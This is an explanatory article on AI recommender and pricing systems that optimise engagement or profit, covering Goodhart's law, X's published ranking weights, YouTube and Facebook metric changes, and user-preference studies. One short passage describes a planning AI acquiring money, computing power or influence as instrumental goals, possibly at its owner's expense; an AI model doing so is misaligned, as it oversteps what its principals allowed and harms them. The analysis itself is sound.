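# AI systems that optimise for engagement or economic extraction, and the risks as they become more capable

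## What does it mean to optimise for engagement or for extraction?

Many of the AI systems people use every day are designed to increase some measure that makes money for their owners. Social media feeds, video sites and news apps rely on recommender systems, programs that choose and order items for each user, and most of these favour whatever the user seems likely to click, watch or answer. Online shops use related software to choose products and prices that increase profit. People have argued for years about whether such systems serve their users well. As the software becomes more capable and companies apply the same commercial measures to chatbots, there is also the question of whether getting better at increasing these measures leaves everyone else better or worse off.

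### Objectives, proxies and Goodhart's law

An objective is the quantity that designers build or train a system to increase, and optimisation is the search for whatever increases it. Suppose the objective of a video site's recommender is minutes watched. It estimates how long a viewer would watch each of several hundred videos and puts the videos with the highest estimates at the top. If the viewer gives up early, the estimate was too high, and the next round of training corrects it.

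Designers can rarely measure exactly what they want. A school wants its pupils to understand mathematics, but it can only count test marks. The marks are a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the school wants. They are a decent proxy while nothing depends on them, since pupils who understand more tend to score more. Once the school ties teachers' pay to the marks, teachers find that drilling past papers raises marks faster than explaining fractions does, so they drill. Marks go up while understanding stays the same or falls, and the head teacher learns less from the results than before.

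This is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes his original wording, that a statistical regularity will "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The better-known version comes from Marilyn Strathern, who was writing about examinations in 1997. FORRT's open research glossary, in its entry *Goodhart's Law*, gives it as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". That is a little too strong, because some test practice does teach mathematics, and marks remain some guide to what pupils know even in a school that drills. According to Manheim and Garrabrant, a metric can help to improve a system up to a point, after which further optimisation is useless or harmful. Continuing to optimise a metric after progress on the true goal begins to fall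 is called overoptimisation, which has its own formal theory.

*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022), a synthesis by researchers from universities, platforms and civil society, uses the same school example. It argues that a measurement seldom captures everything people mean by a value, so most metrics in these systems are proxies. On that view, whether a proxy is a problem depends on how closely it tracks the goal and how strongly the system optimises for it.

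One powerful way to optimise is reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. The program takes an action and receives a score, and an update rule makes high-scoring actions more likely next time. The method is attractive because, after enough rounds, the program can behave in effective ways that nobody wrote down. Its weakness is that the reward doesn't record how the program earned it, just as an exam mark of ninety doesn't show whether a student understood the subject or drilled for the test. Many recommenders have the same weakness, although they use a simpler method, predicting behaviour from past records and sorting by the prediction.

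*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop that included people from seven large platforms. It separates four senses in which a platform can "maximise" something, depending on whose objective is meant. The company has headline goals such as revenue or daily users. Teams have targets over six to twelve months, which they check against a group of users who do not get the new features. Engineers decide whether to launch a single change based on an experiment that typically lasts one or two weeks. The ranking formula uses quantities such as the estimated probability that a particular user will click a particular item.

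These levels can diverge even from the owner's point of view. Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment in which Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer of its quality terms, the parts of the formula that push down clickbait and similar material. After a month, those users were more active by most measures, with about 0.4% more impressions (items shown). After two years, they were less active than everyone else, so a two-week test would probably have favoured a feed that reduced activity in the long run.

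### Engagement, and why companies chose it

Engagement is recorded user behaviour, such as clicks, replies, shares, watch time and return visits. Stray and Halevy's group define it more carefully, as behaviours that arise in the normal course of using a platform and are thought to correlate with value to the user, the platform or someone else. That correlation is an assumption, and it may not hold for a given signal. Cunningham and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for an action on a particular item, and count the choice to come back separately, as retention. The distinction matters when someone says that a company "maximises engagement", because a misleading headline can increase clicks while reducing retention.

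Early recommenders relied on users' ratings rather than on engagement. Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement*, a report on a 2020 workshop, traces recommenders to the mid-1990s on Usenet, then the main discussion forum of the internet. One of the earliest, GroupLens, asked readers to rate each post with a single keystroke and predicted their ratings of other posts from those of similar readers. Netflix's early recommenders also used star ratings. But most people would not rate everything they read or watched, so designers turned to what users did anyway. By the mid-2000s, Google News was choosing stories based on a reader's past clicks.

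Ease of collection explains much of that shift. A platform records behaviour as a by-product of running the service, while surveys try users' patience and paid ratings cost money. Stray and Halevy's group put the difference in volume at many orders of magnitude. Clicks also arrive within seconds of an item appearing, whereas it might take months to learn whether an article left its reader better informed, and nobody might check.

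A company that makes its money from advertising sells chances to show people advertisements, and it has more to sell when users stay longer. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, is one example. In the third quarter of 2025, advertising brought in $50.08 billion of its $51.24 billion revenue, according to BestMediaInfo's *Meta Q3 ad revenue jumps 26 per cent as AI lifts engagement* (2025), and Mark Zuckerberg told investors that AI recommendations had raised time spent by 5% on Facebook and 10% on Threads. A year later, Meta (2026) reported that it had shown 10% more advertisements and that their average price had risen by 14%. Multiplied together, these increases give growth of about 25%, which accounts for nearly all of the 26% rise in revenue.

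Meta made these statements to investors while it had enormous spending on AI to justify, so its claims about what caused the growth deserve some caution. More than half of the growth came from price rather than volume, and price depends on how well advertisements work and how many firms bid for the space, as well as on how long people scroll. Still, Meta warns in its risk factors, reprinted in Quiver Quantitative's *Risk Factors Dashboard*, that a fall in user engagement could significantly harm its revenue.

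Advertising is only part of the explanation. Partnership on AI found that engagement was central to recommendation under every business model, including the BBC's, because a service that nobody engages with has no users. Stray and colleagues add that better content selection often does not lead directly to revenue. A subscription service needs people to keep subscribing, which is different from getting them to click tonight, and sites that carry advertisements often use separate recommenders, with different objectives, for content and advertisements. Engagement and profit are therefore distinct measures, though they often rise together.

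### Attention as a scarce good

Selling audiences to advertisers is much older than the web. Cheap newspapers did it in the nineteenth century, and commercial radio and television later did it with free programmes. People usually trace the economic reasoning behind the phrase "attention economy" to Herbert Simon's *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World* (1971). Simon argued that information consumes the attention of whoever receives it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention".

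Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) also quotes Simon's argument that most of the cost of information falls on the recipient. People quote this point less often, but it matters more here. Simon suggested that his friends work out what a newspaper cost them by adding the cost of reading it to the price. By that reckoning, a free feed also has a cost, which is the time its users spend on it, and they get no bill showing how many hours that is.

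Simon advised that an information system should take in more than it gives out, to save its users' attention. A feed takes in an immense amount and passes on very little of it, but an operator that makes money from users' attention has an incentive to hold that attention rather than save it.

*Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026) models users' attention as the resource a platform draws on to reward the people who make its content, whether with exposure or with cash. Each unit of exposure uses one unit of attention. Cash also uses attention, because the platform raises it by showing advertisements. If a unit of attention to advertising brings in *z* units of money, each unit of money paid to creators uses 1/*z* units of attention. The platform therefore does better to reward a creator with exposure as long as one more unit of it is worth more than *z*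 units of money to the creator.

### Extraction and value creation

Economic extraction means gaining money, data or attention from others by taking a larger share of value without creating more of it. The value that a trade creates is called its surplus, and the buyer and seller divide it. Suppose a kettle costs the seller $20 to make, the buyer would pay up to $50 for it, and the price is $30. The surplus is $30 ($50 minus $20), of which the buyer keeps $20 (consumer surplus) and the seller keeps $10 (profit).

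The seller wants to make $20 and could do so in two ways. The first is to build, at the same cost, a better kettle that this buyer values at $60, and to charge $40. The surplus grows to $40 and the buyer's share stays at $20. The second is to find out that this buyer would pay more for the existing kettle, and to charge $40 for it. The surplus stays at $30 and the buyer's share falls to $10. If a system's only objective is profit, that objective doesn't favour building the better kettle, and it favours raising the price on the existing one if finding out what buyers will pay costs less than engineering.

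"Extraction" here describes where a gain comes from. It does not mean theft, and it need not be illegal or unusual, since every price divides a surplus between buyer and seller. Pursuing profit does not always lead to extraction. Competition can mean that a seller earns an extra $10 on a kettle only by making a better one, which is the standard argument for leaving sellers alone. In practice, gains from extraction are also hard to tell apart from gains from a better product, because nobody directly observes what a buyer would have paid.

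The example carries over to attention. A user who spends an extra half-hour on a video site may have found better videos, or may have found the site harder to put down. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, give some ordinary reasons for engaging with a thing one does not value, among them anger and temptation. The log shows thirty minutes in either case. (Whether behaviour reveals what people want, or whether one should ask them, is an old dispute between revealed and stated preference.)

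### What people mean when they say that an AI system extracts

"Optimising for engagement or extraction" describes three quite different situations. In the simplest, the owner asks for extraction. When a retailer instructs its pricing software to find the most that each customer will pay, the target is the customer's share of the gains from the sale, and software that takes it is working as intended.

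Extraction can also be a side effect of an objective that doesn't mention it. If starting the next episode automatically at midnight adds viewing time, a system trained to increase viewing time will favour it, even if nobody at the video site wants viewers to lose sleep. Changing the measure may only replace one problem with another. Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021) warn in *What are you optimizing for?* that switching from clicks to time in the app could reduce clickbait but increase addiction. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, calls the general pattern "functional, not intended", meaning that the system performs as its designers specified, but on signals that diverge from what people value. She also attributes polarisation and worsening adolescent mental health to this pattern. That much bolder claim needs separate evidence, since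 she argues from existing studies without a new experiment.

The remaining case need not involve commerce. A system that plans ahead might acquire money, computing power or influence because these help with almost any goal, including one as harmless as proving theorems. Researchers call such acquisitions instrumental goals. The system's owner may gain nothing and may be among the people who lose.

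Treating these cases as one causes problems because they differ in both remedies and evidence. The retailer can change its system's instructions, or be required to by law. A better measure of what viewers want might solve much of the video site's problem. Neither change would restrain a system that gathers resources as a means to a harmless goal. Studies of feeds provide direct evidence about side effects, but a program that only ranks videos has no means of opening a bank account, so its behaviour is little evidence of whether a planning system would try to.

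The line between an instruction and a side effect blurs once a company knows about the effect and chooses to keep it. Suppose a company learns that autoplay at midnight makes people lose sleep, but keeps it because it increases viewing time. The software began doing this as a side effect, but its continued use is the company's decision.

### What the two objectives leave out

A company measures engagement and profit when somebody taps, watches or pays. Both figures show what the company gained at that moment, and neither includes what happens to the person afterwards. Those later effects sometimes reach the accounts in another way, such as through a legal settlement. In August 2026 Meta announced an agreement with 52 attorneys general over teen mental health and social media, with payments of up to about $18.59 billion, and it took a charge of $9.89 billion in the following results. A settlement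 does not prove that the feeds caused the harm, but it does add a cost to the accounts that the count of advertisements shown did not include.

The omission is only partial, because people who notice that they are getting a bad deal can leave, which lowers the owner's metric. This is one plausible explanation for Facebook's two-year result with clickbait. The correction is weak when users cannot trace a harm to the product or have no alternative to it. It fails altogether for people who never used the product, such as the residents of a quiet street that fills with traffic because a navigation app sends drivers down it.

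## How does a feed turn engagement into a ranking?

A feed has to choose posts before it knows how the user will react, so recommenders predict the reaction. They gather a pool of posts, estimate how the user would respond to each, combine those estimates into one score per post and sort the posts by score. The best-documented example is X (formerly Twitter), which is the only major social network to have published parts of its ranking code, as Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) notes. Its design seems fairly typical. Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan examined the 2023 code in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* and found the kind of system most major platforms use.

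### Gathering candidates and predicting responses

Running a platform's most accurate model on every post each time someone opens the app would take too much computation, so a faster step first selects a pool of candidates, and only those posts can appear in the feed. Twitter's 2023 system collected about 1,500 candidates, some from accounts the user followed and some from strangers. The version X released in August 2026 collects a few thousand, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an independent blog post that traces the code. One component keeps recent posts by followed accounts in memory. Another represents the viewer and each post as lists of numbers, learned from past behaviour, and retrieves posts whose numbers closely match the viewer's. The viewer's numbers reflect recent activity, so liking three cycling videos in the morning can change which posts enter the pool in the afternoon.

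The ranking model then estimates how likely the viewer is to take various actions on each candidate. It learns from records of how particular viewers responded to particular posts. If the training has gone well, viewers reply to about 3 in every 100 posts that the model gives a 3% chance of a reply. Twitter's system predicted ten types of engagement as of April 2023, according to *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023). The paper also cites a report that TikTok's system predicted how long users would watch a video and whether they would like it or comment. X's August 2026 model makes about sixty predictions for each post, including the chance that the viewer will copy its link, follow its author or report it, and how many seconds they will spend looking at it.

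### The weighted sum

The platform now has many numbers for each post and needs one. It multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁ × P(action 1) + w₂ × P(action 2) + …

P is the predicted probability that this viewer takes the action, and w is how much the company counts that action for or against a post. Twitter published its weights in 2023. landian.news' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost and 13.5 for a reply, and the *Engagement Weight Calculator* has the same figures for likes and replies.

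Suppose the system has to order two posts for one viewer. Post A is a friend's photograph of a new puppy, and post B is a stranger's sneer at a politician the viewer admires. If likes and replies are the only actions that count, the scores are:

| | P(like) | P(reply) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post A (puppy) | 0.10 | 0.005 | 0.5 × 0.10 + 13.5 × 0.005 = 0.1175 |
| Post B (sneer) | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.5 × 0.02 + 13.5 × 0.03 = 0.415 |

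Post B scores about three and a half times as much as post A because of the weight on replies, even though the viewer is five times as likely to like post A. The two posts tie when that weight is 1.6, and post B ranks first at any higher weight. Only the ratios between weights affect the order, since doubling every weight would double every score.

*A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that the formula uses the chance that this viewer will like or report a post, not the number of likes and reports the post has received. In the August 2026 code, a like still has a weight of 0.5 and a report has a weight of −234, which soon led to the mistaken claim that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are rare, so their weight has to be large to have any effect. With the 2026 reply weight of 5, post B would score 0.16, and a one-in-a-thousand chance that the viewer reports it would subtract 0.234, making the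 score negative.

The order also depends on steps after the weighted sum. To keep one author from filling the page, X multiplies the score of an author's second post in the same feed by 0.625, the third by about 0.44, and so on down to a minimum of 0.25. It multiplies the scores of strangers' posts by 0.75. It then picks 50 posts but shows only 35, because separate visibility rules will remove some. These rules include 26 extra checks for posts by people the viewer doesn't follow. X's 2023 code repository, *the algorithm*, lists protecting revenue as one purpose of such filters, alongside legal compliance and user trust. Finally, the software inserts advertisements, and it may move ordinary posts so that each advertisement sits beside suitable content.

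### Choosing between versions

Engineers constantly propose changes to these systems and mostly choose between them with A/B tests. They give a new version to a random group of users, leave everyone else on the old one and compare the two groups. Because assignment is random, a difference larger than random variation would produce is probably an effect of the change. Milli, Carroll and colleagues report that randomised experiments at Twitter showed people spent more time on the platform with the ranked timeline than with a chronological one. Twitter's own engineers, writing for TensorFlow (2019), a machine-learning software project, said that ranking also led to more conversations and return visits, and that users reported greater satisfaction in surveys.

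A long series of A/B tests is itself a kind of optimisation. Suppose a team tests 200 changes in a year and launches the 40 that each raise daily use by 0.1%. If the gains persist and combine, daily use ends the year about 4% higher. The team doesn't need to know why any of the changes worked, just as a farmer who breeds only from the heaviest pigs gets heavier pigs without knowing any genetics. Daily use can therefore become an objective of the whole system even if the ranking formula has no term for it.

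A/B testing can only select for effects that the test detects. A short test can miss later effects. In Facebook's experiment with clickbait, the result after two years was the reverse of the result after one month. The test also divides readers into two groups, while authors write for both. If a new formula favours angry replies, some authors will learn over the following months to provoke them, and readers on the old version will see those posts too. The comparison between the two groups then understates the effect of the change.

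### What the model learns and what people decide

Training rewards the prediction model in such a feed only for accuracy, so a correct forecast that nobody will reply counts as much as a correct forecast that somebody will. A company could use the same model with a negative weight on replies to build a feed that avoids arguments. The feed favours posts likely to get replies because people at the company chose to give replies a positive weight and to sort posts by their total score.

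Designers can also change the weights without retraining any model. In the first weights Twitter published, a reply was worth 27 reposts, and a reply that the author then answered was worth 75, according to *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. Twitter soon halved the figure for a reply to 13.5. Narayanan writes in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that the company kept the weights apart from the rest of the code because it adjusts them so often. Stray and colleagues write that designers can also add a goal to the model's training, favour changes that improve a chosen measure when deciding what to launch, or add and remove items as the feed loads.

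The engineers who settled on 13.5 decided how much replies should count, but they did not choose which posts to favour. The model learned from the behaviour of millions of users which posts would get replies. Narayanan argues that the data matters much more than the code, since two different algorithms trained on the same behaviour will usually act more alike than one algorithm trained on two sets of data. The objective therefore comes partly from the company and partly from what the model learned from users, and a company can be responsible for a feed even when its contents surprise the company.

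### YouTube's move to watch time

Stray and colleagues report that Yahoo and Facebook began to use dwell time, the time a user spends on a page before returning to the recommendations, to curb clickbait. YouTube made a similar change in 2012, when its suggestions began to favour videos that would add to total viewing time. They had previously favoured videos that got views, which the company said at the time rewarded attracting clicks over keeping viewers interested.

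If 10% of people click a video with a misleading thumbnail and give up after 30 seconds, it averages 3 seconds of watch time each time YouTube shows it. If 4% click a plainly labelled lecture and watch for five minutes, it averages 12 seconds. Ranking by expected watch time instead of clicks would therefore move the lecture above the misleading video. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (2016), by YouTube engineers Covington, Adams and Sargin, describes how they trained a model to estimate watch time by weighting each clicked video by the time people spent watching it. The paper adds that YouTube kept tuning the final ranking through live A/B tests.

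YouTube expected to lose some clicks when it began ranking videos by watch time. Cristos Goodrow, one of its engineering executives, wrote in 2021 that views immediately fell by 20% and that the company kept the change anyway. YouTube later set a target of a billion hours of viewing a day and reached it in 2016, but that total is poor evidence about the ranking change because smartphones and a growing audience must account for a good part of it. Watch time is also a biased measure. It can favour a rambling ten-minute video over a two-minute one that answers the viewer's question completely.

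### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's feed would give more weight to conversation between people and less to material they consumed passively. He said he expected people to spend less time on the site as a result. Facebook had already begun to show fewer viral videos, which he told investors had cut use by about 50 million hours a day. Stray and colleagues call the feed's new measure, "meaningful social interactions", an explicit proxy for well-being. They noted in 2021 that Facebook had published nothing on whether well-being improved.

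Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, disclosed documents in 2021 that made the weights public. The Wall Street Journal reported that a like earned one point, a reaction emoji five and a substantial comment thirty, with more if the two people were close. It reported that Facebook also wanted to reverse a decline in posting and commenting. Facebook's researchers then warned that publishers and political parties were making their posts angrier because anger drew comments.

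Facebook revised the formula piece by piece. The Washington Post reported that the company cut the weight of the angry emoji in stages and set it to zero in September 2020, after which users saw less misinformation and were as active as before. According to an internal memo from April 2020 quoted by the Journal, Zuckerberg did not want to extend one fix to all content if it would noticeably reduce meaningful social interactions. Facebook had adopted that measure as a stand-in for well-being, but it became a reason to turn down a change that staff thought would make the feed healthier.

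### What X has published since 2023

X's disclosures have been valuable but hard to interpret. *Twitter's Recommendation Algorithm* (2023) quotes an early reading of the code in which a like boosted a post 30-fold and a reply gave no boost. Those figures came from a different component, and the real weights were roughly the opposite. In January 2026 the company published a rebuilt system based on the design of Grok, the language model of its sister company xAI, and X's owner, Elon Musk, promised updates every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. Researchers complained that the release told them little about how the feed behaves. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* similarly objects that outsiders cannot tell what data the model has learned from.

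The August 2026 release was 10 to 15 times larger and included the weights, but X held back the Grok systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules, Kumari reports in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*. A reply now had a weight of 5, while a like had stayed at 0.5 throughout. A reply's weight had therefore fallen from 54 times that of a like to 27 times and then to 10 times, though the comparison is rough because the model and its list of predicted actions had changed so much.

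X had also begun to treat some replies differently from others. In July its head of product, Nikita Bier, admitted that the ranking had been missing data about people who follow each other. Birchtree's *X is a platform built for combat (they say they’re fixing it)* connects this failing with the site's constant arguments. In August Bier said that the reply prediction had been the largest contributor to "ragebait", posts designed to make people angry. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* quotes him as saying that X had given the reply predictor a 15-fold boost for friends' posts. However, the code adds 15 to the usual weight of 5, which only quadruples it to 20.

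That is enough to reverse the order of the puppy and the sneer in the example. At the ordinary 2026 weights, the friend's puppy post scores 0.075 and the stranger's sneer scores 0.12 after the deduction for strangers. Raising the reply weight to 20 for the friend's post increases its score to 0.15, which puts it first. Bier claimed that the change had greatly reduced ragebait, but he offered no data that outsiders could check. Engadget's reporter disagreed, based on one personal feed.

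Mick tracks the adjustments up to December 2026 in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*. He is an X user who reviews each release with the help of an AI model, so his figures need some caution. The penalty for a predicted tap on "not interested" rose from 43.2 in August to 47.52, then 52.272, and eventually 55.72. The first two rises are exactly 10%, which looks like manual adjustment. The weight of a like rose to 0.708 over the same months, so the penalty fell from the equivalent of about 86 likes to about 79.

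Mick also describes new labels for posts that bait people into replying. In X's code, the predicted replies to a labelled post do not count towards its score. The reply prediction alone cannot distinguish these posts from ones that people want to discuss, so X has added a second model to do this. One switch is missing from the public code, and Mick could not confirm that the rule had taken effect.

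## Do people want what they engage with?

A reply to a post doesn't show whether the person welcomed it or wished never to see another like it. Ranking posts by predicted behaviour assumes that people mostly want what they respond to.

### Revealed and stated preference

Economists distinguish two kinds of evidence about what people want. A revealed preference is inferred from behaviour. If a customer buys tea when coffee costs the same, she presumably prefers tea. A stated preference is what she says she prefers when asked. Economists have tended to trust behaviour more. Milli and colleagues give the usual reasons in the 2025 version of their Twitter study. What people say may not predict what they do, and it may depend on what they think the questioner hopes to hear.

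Engagement-based ranking relies on the same trust. If a viewer watches cooking videos to the end, the recommender raises its estimates for cooking videos and shows her more of them. This is reasonable if she chooses what she would, on reflection, want to choose, and if her choices show how much she cares as well as which option she took. Both conditions are more plausible for someone who spends days and a good deal of money buying a sofa than for someone who pauses for four seconds on a video of a car crash.

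Platforms survey users about individual posts ("How interested are you in this post?") and offer "show less" buttons. But few people answer the surveys or press the buttons, and Milli and colleagues report that engagement still dominates ranking.

### A user with two selves

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, presents a mathematical model of a platform that aims only to make its users happy but can still make them worse off, because it judges their happiness from their behaviour. The paper introduces the model with the example of a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host, who wants only to please, could conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that somebody will take it away.

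Each user in the model has an impulsive self and a reflective self. The impulsive self reacts only to the item on the screen. If the item appeals to it, the user goes straight on to the next one without considering whether to stop. If the item doesn't appeal to it, the reflective self decides whether to leave. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app in the first place, and it does so by looking ahead to how the whole visit will probably go. Four quantities describe the situation:

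- *v* is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested.
- *W* is the value of whatever else the user could do in the time one item takes.
- *q* is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- *p* is the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive self. The paper calls this "moreishness".

A visit has two phases. While the reflective self is interested, the user gains *v* − *W* per item, and this phase lasts 1/(1 − *q*) items on average. After that, items are worth nothing to the reflective self and each one costs *W*, but the user can get away only when an item fails to appeal to the impulsive self. That adds *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average. Adding the phases together gives:

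expected session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

expected utility = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

Utility here means the visit's value to the user's reflective self. If that value would be negative, the user stays away and the session length is zero.

Take *W* = 1 and *v* = 3, and compare a starting feed with two altered ones:

| Feed | *p* | *q* | Items per session | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
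| Starting point | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| Harder to put down | 0.75 | 0.5 | 5 | 1 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 10 |

Both changes lengthen the average session from two items to five, but one cuts the user's utility by three-quarters and the other more than doubles it. A platform that measured only session length in its A/B tests would judge them equally successful.

If the platform keeps making the feed harder to put down, sessions reach six items at *p* = 0.8, where the user's utility is zero. Beyond that point the user gives up the app. Engagement would climb steadily and then drop to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to heavy users who suddenly announce that they are deleting their accounts.

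A feed can also lengthen sessions by wasting people's time. Someone who wants to know how to pair headphones with a phone is best served by one short, clear video, but showing them five poor ones makes the session longer. In the model, this raises *q*, because the user still needs an answer, and lowers *v*.

Engagement can still be a good proxy, because gripping material is often better. Suppose that *v* rises with moreishness, so that *v* = 3 + 2*p*, and *q* stays at 0.5. Utility and session length then increase together until *p* reaches 0.5, where the user views three items on average and gets a utility of 5. A platform that maximised session length would keep raising *p* until the user viewed about nine and a half items, by which point utility would have fallen to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that if no available content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value,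 maximising engagement gives users nearly the best result possible. It can therefore work for a library of science lectures even if it fails for celebrity gossip.

The model is an argument about what could happen, with no data on how often it does. It also counts only the reflective self's valuation, though somebody may disapprove of an evening spent on silly videos that in fact did them good. The model is optimistic in assuming that the reflective self correctly foresees its own lapses, and so never opens an app that will leave it worse off on average. A person who underestimates their lapses would keep coming back past the point where utility reaches zero.

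### What a click leaves out

Users with perfect self-control can lose out as well, since a click doesn't show how much they wanted the thing they clicked. Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024), in *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, model users who always take the best option in front of them. On each visit the platform recommends two items, and the user picks one or neither. Popular items have some value for everybody, while niche items have high value for a few people and negative value for the rest. The platform can't tell who those few are until it has shown them niche items.

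In the paper's main example, a user who sees two popular items picks one of them about 84% of the time. Finding the niche that this user loves could therefore raise the click rate by at most 16 percentage points, however much it added to the user's enjoyment. Showing niche items to everyone else reduces clicks. The paper proves that when users who love them are rare enough, a platform maximises engagement by never showing niche items to anyone.

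Besbes and colleagues compare the engagement-maximising feed with a mixed policy, which starts by showing one item of each type and drops the niche items if the user's choices suggest a lack of interest. The loss of engagement depends on how much the platform cares about later visits. If the platform gives each visit 99% of the weight of the one before, the mixed policy lowers engagement by 0.12% and raises user utility by 53.4%. If the platform cares only about the current visit, the policy lowers engagement by 10.6% and raises utility by 29.3%.

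The 53% follows from how the paper assigns values and is not an estimate for any real service. If one user in a hundred loves the niche, a niche item is worth 99 units to that user, while a visit with only popular items is worth about 1.9 units on average. Averaged over all hundred users, the enthusiast's gain is nearly one unit each, or a little over half of 1.9. The model makes enthusiasts keener the rarer they are, and the gain would shrink if they were milder. The lopsided trade seems more robust than the exact figure, since it reappeared in many of the paper's simulations with other distributions of taste.

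### Asking Twitter users about their own tweets

Milli and colleagues tested the assumption on real feeds. Over two weeks in February 2023, they recruited 806 American Twitter users, who installed a browser extension. It collected the first ten tweets Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, and hid them while it did so. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it.

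The chronological set matters because people choose whom to follow. If someone follows angry commentators, an angry feed may be what they asked for. Comparing the two sets shows what the ranking added beyond that choice.

The paper reports its results in standard deviations (SD). An SD measures how widely scores spread around their average, and in a bell-shaped distribution about two-thirds of scores lie within one SD of it. The paper divides each difference by the SD of the chronological tweets, which makes answers on different scales comparable. If the scores were bell-shaped, a difference of 0.47 SD would mean that the average tweet from the algorithm was angrier than about 68% of the chronological ones, compared with 50% if there were no difference. Participants chose from a few fixed answers, so such conversions are rough.

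| What participants reported | Algorithm compared with chronological order |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 SD |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 SD |
| Hostility to a political out-group | +0.24 SD |
| Reader's own anger | +0.27 SD |
| Reader's own happiness | +0.12 SD |
| Reader's opinion of the other political side | −0.17 SD |
| Wanting tweets like these (all tweets) | +0.06 SD |
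| Wanting tweets like these (political tweets) | −0.18 SD |

The ranking showed people angrier and more hostile political tweets than their own follow lists supplied, and people said they wanted these tweets less. Milli and colleagues also had GPT-4, a language model, judge the content of the tweets, with broadly the same results, so readers were probably not just imagining the extra anger.

Across all tweets, participants slightly preferred the algorithm's choices, presumably because it did better on subjects other than politics. This counts against the view that engagement ranking simply gives people what they don't want. But the gain over chronological order was only 0.06 SD, which is very small for an elaborate prediction system. People's behaviour would have suggested a stronger preference. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time with the ranked feed, and a later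 randomised experiment with 4,965 users, which Nature Asia summarises, also found that they engaged more with it.

The study's participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national survey. The study also captured only a single moment, so it provides little evidence about lasting effects. The comparison may underestimate the ranking's effect. People tend to follow accounts that the algorithm has already shown them, so over the years it has shaped the chronological feed too.

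### What a feed built from stated preferences looked like

The researchers then built a third feed from the same answers. They scored each of a person's roughly twenty tweets 1 if the person wanted tweets like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't, and kept the top ten. Compared with the engagement-based feed, this one contained less anger, sadness and anxiety, and readers felt happier. It was also less partisan and hostile.

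However, most of the fall in partisanship and hostility came from showing readers fewer tweets from their political opponents. The new feed contained less hostility towards the reader's own camp, but about as much towards the opponents. Readers' feelings about the two camps did not differ significantly between this feed and the engagement-based one.

That complicates the idea that people's reflective preferences are wise and their impulses override them. Earlier research on Facebook by Agan and others found that ranking by stated preference reduced people's exposure to their own racial or religious group, which suggests that people favour those groups largely automatically. In politics, though, people seem to favour their own side deliberately.

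The pool had only twenty tweets, about half of them picked by engagement ranking, so it may have contained few polite tweets from the other side. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, the feed became much less hostile without showing readers more tweets from their own side. This was a simulation, and nobody used the new feed over an extended period.

### Values on X

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) asked people about their principles instead of their opinions of particular posts. The researchers recruited 715 American users of X in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Participants reported how strongly they held each of 19 values, such as caring, tradition and security, from a scheme by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. A language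 model trained on human judgements estimated which values each post expressed. The researchers then measured which values made a post from an account the participant followed more likely to reach the algorithmic "For You" feed.

The correlation between two rankings runs from +1 (the same order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (the reverse order). People's rankings of their own values correlated at 0.30 with the rankings of values in posts from accounts they followed, so they had chosen accounts that broadly suited them. The correlation between their own values and those the algorithm amplified was −0.15. The algorithm gave more prominence to posts about obeying rules, public security and tradition, and less to posts about caring and dependability.

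The mismatch differed by party. The correlation was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans, and in a replication the Republican figure was slightly positive, at 0.04. It is therefore fair to say that the algorithm works against the average participant's values, but for Republicans that claim is weak or wrong.

The paper's explanation depends on replies. People mostly liked and reposted posts that matched their values, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41 depending on party and action. For replies, the correlation was close to zero (0.06 for Republicans and −0.07 for Democrats). Replies made up only 6.8% of recorded engagement, but under X's published weights a predicted reply had counted up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. If people reply to posts that offend them, a few replies could outweigh many likes and lead the feed to show them more of those posts.

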